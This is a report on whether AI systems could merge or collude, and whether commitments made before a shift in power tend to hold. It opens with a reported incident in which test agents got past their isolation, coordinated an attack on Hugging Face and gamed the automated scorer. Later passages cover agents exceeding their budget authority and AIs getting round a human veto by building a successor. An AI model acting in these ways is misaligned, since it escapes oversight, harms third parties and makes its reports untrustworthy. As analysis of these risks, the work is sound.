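In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. They divided the work and developed rules for coordinating it. Some took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. The investigators had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis, so some details may be wrong.

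The incident is strong evidence that AIs can organise themselves on a large scale without permission or proof that the others are trustworthy. It also weakens Barnett's expectation that people will notice in time. The attack began on July 11, three days after the first message on the agents' main channel. Even if coordination improves gradually from one model to the next, people could still find that a particular group of agents has gone from isolation to a joint operation over a weekend.

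The incident is much weaker evidence about merging. Many of the agents' tasks turned out to be impossible, and these agents shared the aim of tricking the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They didn't have to agree on how to weigh rival goals, and they didn't build a successor to pursue a compromise. The incident also didn't test whether AIs refuse to deal with a corrigible partner, because OpenAI could stop any of the agents.

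### Whom the agent speaks for, and how well

Even if a corrigible AI can join a merger, somebody has to decide whose wishes it represents. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argued that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of its users, developers and society. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the organisation that deploys an agent and the one that operates it, and treats the choice between them as partly political.

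A merger would write the choice into the successor's goals. If the developer can rewrite the AI and its users can't, the AI probably speaks for the developer whenever the two disagree, even if millions of people think of it as theirs. A partner would also need to know who is allowed to shut the AI down, because merging with an AI that obeys anyone is more dangerous than merging with one that obeys only its legitimate principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it an unsolved problem to design an AI that accepts correction from the right people but refuses to help with misuse.

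Agents already bargain for people in experiments, and how well a person does depends partly on the agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had a fixed budget. They compared prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing, using the price when DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, played both sides as the baseline. Sellers with a weaker agent got 7% to 14% less than the baseline when selling to DeepSeek-R1, while buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more.

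Some agents also exceeded their authority by going over the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest models, did so in about 12% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than 2%. Several models revealed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. An agent negotiating a merger might likewise reveal the lowest weight that people would accept, and would then probably get them little more than that.

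The models in these tests are old, and a bigger model doesn't always bargain better. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that larger models did better within the Gemini series, but it found no clear pattern across all the models. Buyers did worse against a monopoly seller, whichever model represented them. Having a good agent may therefore matter less than having somebody else to deal with, which is a reason to worry about being the last party outside a merger.

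Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings without asking them for approval. In December 2025, 69 employees each got a budget of $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

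Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. This was a friendly market among colleagues at one company, so we can't infer from it how agents would behave in a conflict between great powers. But a bad deal would be harder to recognize in a merger, because almost nobody could tell whether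 a weight of 0.3 in a joint successor was fair or terrible, whereas anybody can look up the price of a used bicycle.

### Experiments that would help settle it

Researchers could test much of this with current models:

- They could rerun a market like Project Deal and give some owners the power to cancel or rewrite a deal afterwards, with a probability that the other side knows. If agents refuse to trade even when that probability is 5%, Dai's argument looks strong. If they only ask for a better price, human control has a cost but doesn't exclude anyone.
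- They could vary the kind of control, for instance by comparing an off-switch, a right to rewrite, and a rewrite that needs both owners. This would show which kind of veto a partner will accept, and how much people have to give up for it.
- They could give two small models different goals, let them design and train a joint successor, and then measure whether it serves both goals in situations that neither model had tested. Comparing ordinary networks with ones built to have separable goals would also show how much performance the separation costs.
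- They could confront the successor with a third system that makes threats, as in the paperclip story, and check whether a rule against later changes holds.
- They could let independent auditors examine the deals agents make, and see whether owners with a weak agent find out that they have done badly.

Small models may not try to deceive their testers, and stronger ones may behave differently when they recognise a test. The results would therefore be better evidence about the next few years than about superintelligence. But during those years people can still decide how much control to build into the AI that represents them.

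## Whether terms agreed in advance have held

A guarantee that people build into an AI, or obtain from one, helps them only if the stronger side keeps it after power has shifted. Nobody has tested whether AIs that bargain for themselves would keep such guarantees. But companies and states have often made promises shortly before one side became much stronger or richer, and several AI developers have made promises about AI.

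### What DeepMind obtained from Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also shown interest, so the founders could ask for more than money. They reportedly got Google to agree to set up an ethics board and to bar military use of DeepMind's technology. Google never published the agreement or named the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it kept its word, though the founders could complain or resign if it didn't.

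After the sale, DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. By then Google owned the laboratory and covered its losses. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Two years later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. This merger of two AI developers required only their common owner's agreement. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, became head of the combined laboratory.

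The military condition weakened more slowly. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with armed forces. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons ban from its principles, and Hassabis co-signed the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. The 2014 terms are secret, so it's unclear whether any of this broke them, but the founders clearly had more bargaining power before they sold.

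### OpenAI's promise to help a rival, and its cap on profits

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise close to a merger agreed in advance. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

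OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and the charter leaves the details to later agreements. No rival can sue for the promised help. The promise would also apply when it was hardest to keep, with a rival close to building AGI first. OpenAI has never publicly named a project that met the conditions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company couldn't let competitors gain ground, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He could believe that and still intend to honour the charter, but OpenAI doesn't sound as if it is preparing to stop competing.

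OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and over the following weekend it talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Ilya Sutskever, then a board member, later testified that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the idea went no further.

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without staff. People who hold a veto over an AI merger could be in the same position if the AIs do all the work.

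The cap on profits lasted longer. When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, the first ones could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the investors' limits would go to the nonprofit, so that everyone would benefit if AGI turned out to be worth far more than an ordinary business. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit got about 26% of them, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

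As a simplified example of what the nonprofit gave up, suppose the investors' limits added up to $1 trillion (an invented figure) and the nonprofit would have got nothing until the investors reached them. This example leaves out the right to extra shares.

| What OpenAI turns out to be worth | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
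| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the shares up to about $1.35 trillion and worse beyond that. It loses most in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected to the removal of the cap, but they allowed it. They had already objected to OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control over the business, which OpenAI dropped in May 2025 after talks with them. The nonprofit still appoints the company's board. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company for straying from its founding mission and lost, according to myMotherLode's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts*.

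### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. The company wrote the policy and could revise it, which it did in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It relies more on publishing safety plans and risk reports.

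Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it was equally true in 2023. Keeping the promise had since become more expensive, because pausing costs a company more when it has far more revenue and its rivals are close behind. myMotherLode reported that by late 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and the company had filed to go public.

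Nobody had given Anthropic anything specific in return for the pledge, so nobody could claim compensation when the company dropped it. Critics could point out the change and employees could resign over it, but Anthropic was in a race and evidently found those consequences acceptable.

### A plan to pool the atomic bomb

The United States made a more ambitious offer in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous step of nuclear production, from uranium mining onwards. Once the controls worked, the US would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The authority's members would punish any country that cheated, and the great powers couldn't veto the punishment.

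The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with every country banning and destroying its atomic weapons before governments discussed controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto.

Either order required one side to trust the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its programme while the US still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the US would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check what happened in Soviet laboratories. President Truman told Baruch that the US shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm. In July, during the talks, the US tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

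The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it needed Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan can't show whether such terms would have lasted, because the two sides never agreed on any. It does show why merging AI projects early could be hard to arrange. The United States made its offer before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but after everyone knew who was ahead. Uncertainty about who would lead no longer gave both sides a reason to agree, and the Soviet Union had reason to expect a better bargaining position within a few years. A company or country that is behind in AI but catching up could refuse a merger for the same reason. Perhaps, too, neither government wanted a deal badly enough for the order of the steps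 to matter.

### Equal votes in the Senate

The American states made a bargain in 1787 that has lasted much better. Delegates from the large states wanted representation by population in both houses of Congress, while those from the small states wanted equal votes. They voted five states to four, with Massachusetts split, to have one house based on population and one with equal votes for each state. Article V of the Constitution adds that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

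The small states got so much partly because they already had equal power under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the thirteen states. Each state had one vote, and any amendment needed the approval of all thirteen. If the talks had failed, the small states would have kept that power, at least on paper.

In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, counting those it enslaved. In 2020 California had almost 70 times as many as Wyoming. The term survived this enormous shift for several reasons:

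- The small states can defend it themselves. Even an ordinary amendment needs three quarters of the states, so the thirteen smallest could block one, although they have less than 5% of the population.
- Breaking it would be very expensive. Courts, officials and the army all take their authority from the same Constitution, and a government that ignored one of its plainest clauses would put the others in doubt.
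- The large states still want what the union provides, such as a common market and a common defence.
- They also have little reason to act together. California and Texas would both gain seats if population decided, but they disagree about what to do with them.

The clause protected states less after they had lost a war, because the winning side decided when it applied to them again. In December 1865 Congress refused to seat senators from the defeated South, and it made most of those states ratify a constitutional amendment before it readmitted them. Its justification was that they had rebelled and had no lawful governments.

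The enslaved people who counted towards Virginia's population had no part in the bargain, so its durability isn't a reason to admire everything about it. Article V also protected the import of slaves from any amendment until 1808, and that term held until it ran out.

The Articles of Confederation themselves did not hold. They required every state's consent for any change, but the delegates of 1787 decided that their new constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. The new government started in 1789 with eleven states. Rhode Island had refused to send delegates, and it still had not ratified in May 1790, when the new Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Rhode Island voted to join eleven days later, by 34 to 32.

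Rhode Island could veto changes to the old union, but the other states left and built a new one. AIs could get around a human veto the same way, by moving everything important to a joint successor. As with a shutdown button, the terms would have to cover successors, and someone would have to be able to stop the AIs from building one anyway.

### Why some terms held

The stronger side has a reason to keep its word as long as breaking it would cost more than it gained. Let G be the gain from breaking a term, F the penalty, p the chance that somebody imposes the penalty, and V the value of the future cooperation that the stronger side would lose. Keeping the term pays if

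G < p × F + V

Suppose G is 10, F is 12, p is 50% and V is 6. The right side comes to 12, so the term holds. If the stronger side then stops needing its partner and V falls to 1, the right side drops to 7, and the term would hold only if p rose above 75%. Outside enforcement can therefore replace mutual need, but the enforcer has to be reliable and strong enough to impose the penalty.

| Term | Who else could block a breach? | Did the stronger side still need the people it protected? | What happened |
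|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's limit on military use | Nobody with a public right to | Less, once Google owned the laboratory | Google dropped its own public version |
| OpenAI's cap on profits | Two attorneys general | Hardly, since the cap protected the public at large | They let it go |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | The same two | It needed the officials' cooperation to restructure | Survived |
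| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Nobody | Hardly, since the pledge also protected the public | Anthropic removed it |
| Unanimity under the Articles | Each state, within the old union | Eleven states could manage without two | The others built a new union |
| Equal votes in the Senate | Each state, and in practice any thirteen | It needed the union, though no single small state | Survived, with a gap after the Civil War |

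The two OpenAI terms are the most useful comparison because they involved the same company, year and officials. An outside enforcer wasn't enough, because the enforcer could accept something else in exchange. The people who might have benefited from the cap were only beneficiaries in the sense used earlier. They couldn't refuse the exchange, and most never heard of it. Wyoming, by contrast, doesn't depend on an official in another state to defend its senators.

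The terms of Intelsat fit this pattern less neatly, because the US gave up only votes that it expected to lose anyway.

These cases are weak evidence for any general rule. The Senate clause is famous because it has lasted, and broken promises by AI companies make news, while few people hear about an ordinary contract that both sides keep. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often such promises survive. It's also hard to say which possible cause has mattered most in preserving the Senate clause, because the small states have a veto, benefit from the threat of a damaging constitutional collapse, and belong to a union the large states want.

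All the parties were also human institutions. Judges, soldiers and clerks enforced the terms, and no party became a thousand times more capable than another. A rising AI could have a much worse commitment problem, because p and V might both fall towards zero. But it might be able to build a successor that reliably keeps a term, which no government has managed. History gives little guidance on whether that would work, but more reason to doubt that a promise will last just because it was sincere.

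### What governments and developers had agreed by December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. In the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board supervise all this.

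The accord is one page long and isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a way of testing. So each company can choose who examines it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

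In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, which DeepMind's secret terms did not, but they don't give anyone a way to punish it. The accord mentions that governments might later turn its steps into law, which would change p in the formula much more than another signature would.

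Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, and the body is modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Li Jia wrote on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that it would accredit auditors and work out how companies carry out safety promises they have already made. As rivals, the three companies have a motive to catch each other cheating, but they would also share an interest in rules they can all meet.

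Six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the US, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

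The US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Before a further summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

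Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included this. China's news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An oral understanding between two leaders, without the inspectors that the draft treaties propose, is about as weak as an agreement between states can be. It may still be a useful start, and a working incident channel could matter a great deal in a crisis like the one in the scenario.

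None of these agreements covers combining AI systems. They don't specify who would have to consent to a merger, whether a joint successor would need a separate test, or what the public would get. A company could keep every promise in the accord while its owners merged it with a rival. The promised controls against unintended access to other systems could make a secret deal between AIs harder, but only if the monitors recognised the deal.

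### Mergers among AI developers

Companies have been buying each other without any such terms. In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. Some SpaceX investors protested that the deal was a bailout and that Musk was a controlling shareholder of both companies, myMotherLode reported. They had a financial interest in the deal but very little power to block it, and it went ahead.

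In September two smaller model developers, Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, agreed to merge in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Of the deals in 2026, this is the closest to the merger of Elaris and NeuroMorph in the scenario, but it does little to end the race because neither company was among the leaders.

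The other deals mostly joined different parts of the industry:

- The chipmaker AMD took over World Labs, which builds models of 3D environments, on 13 November. It paid about $8.2 billion in shares, according to ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026). The World Labs team will continue its own research and help AMD design hardware, as DQ Channels' *AMD Acquires World Labs to Strengthen Its AI Ambitions* described.
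- Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*, expected the purchase to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.
- In November Meta bought Conductor, whose app runs several coding agents at once, according to Dina (2026), in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*, and OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, a maker of tools for programmers.

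Rivals also trade with each other. Shivam reported that Apple is basing its future models on Google's Gemini, and OpenAI plans to buy chips from Google, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google AI chips to expand computing capacity*. Contracts like these make companies more dependent on each other, which could make them more likely to keep later promises. They can also give the supplier leverage over the customer.

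By early December no two of the leading developers had publicly agreed to combine their systems, though they had at least considered it. In the briefing to OpenAI staff that The News International described, Altman outlined three ways the race might end. The main laboratories might merge or pool their research in an international consortium that supplied models to the participating countries. One company might become powerful enough to destroy its rivals' chips, an outcome he called terrible. He reportedly preferred the third, in which the laboratories stay separate and an international agency inspects them.

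A merger of the leading AI companies would also have to get past competition law. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the companies' cooperation on safety had already made many people suspect ulterior motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government to mediate that cooperation or at least enable it. If the companies need the government's help just to agree on safety standards, they will need much more to merge, and the government could ask for terms in return.
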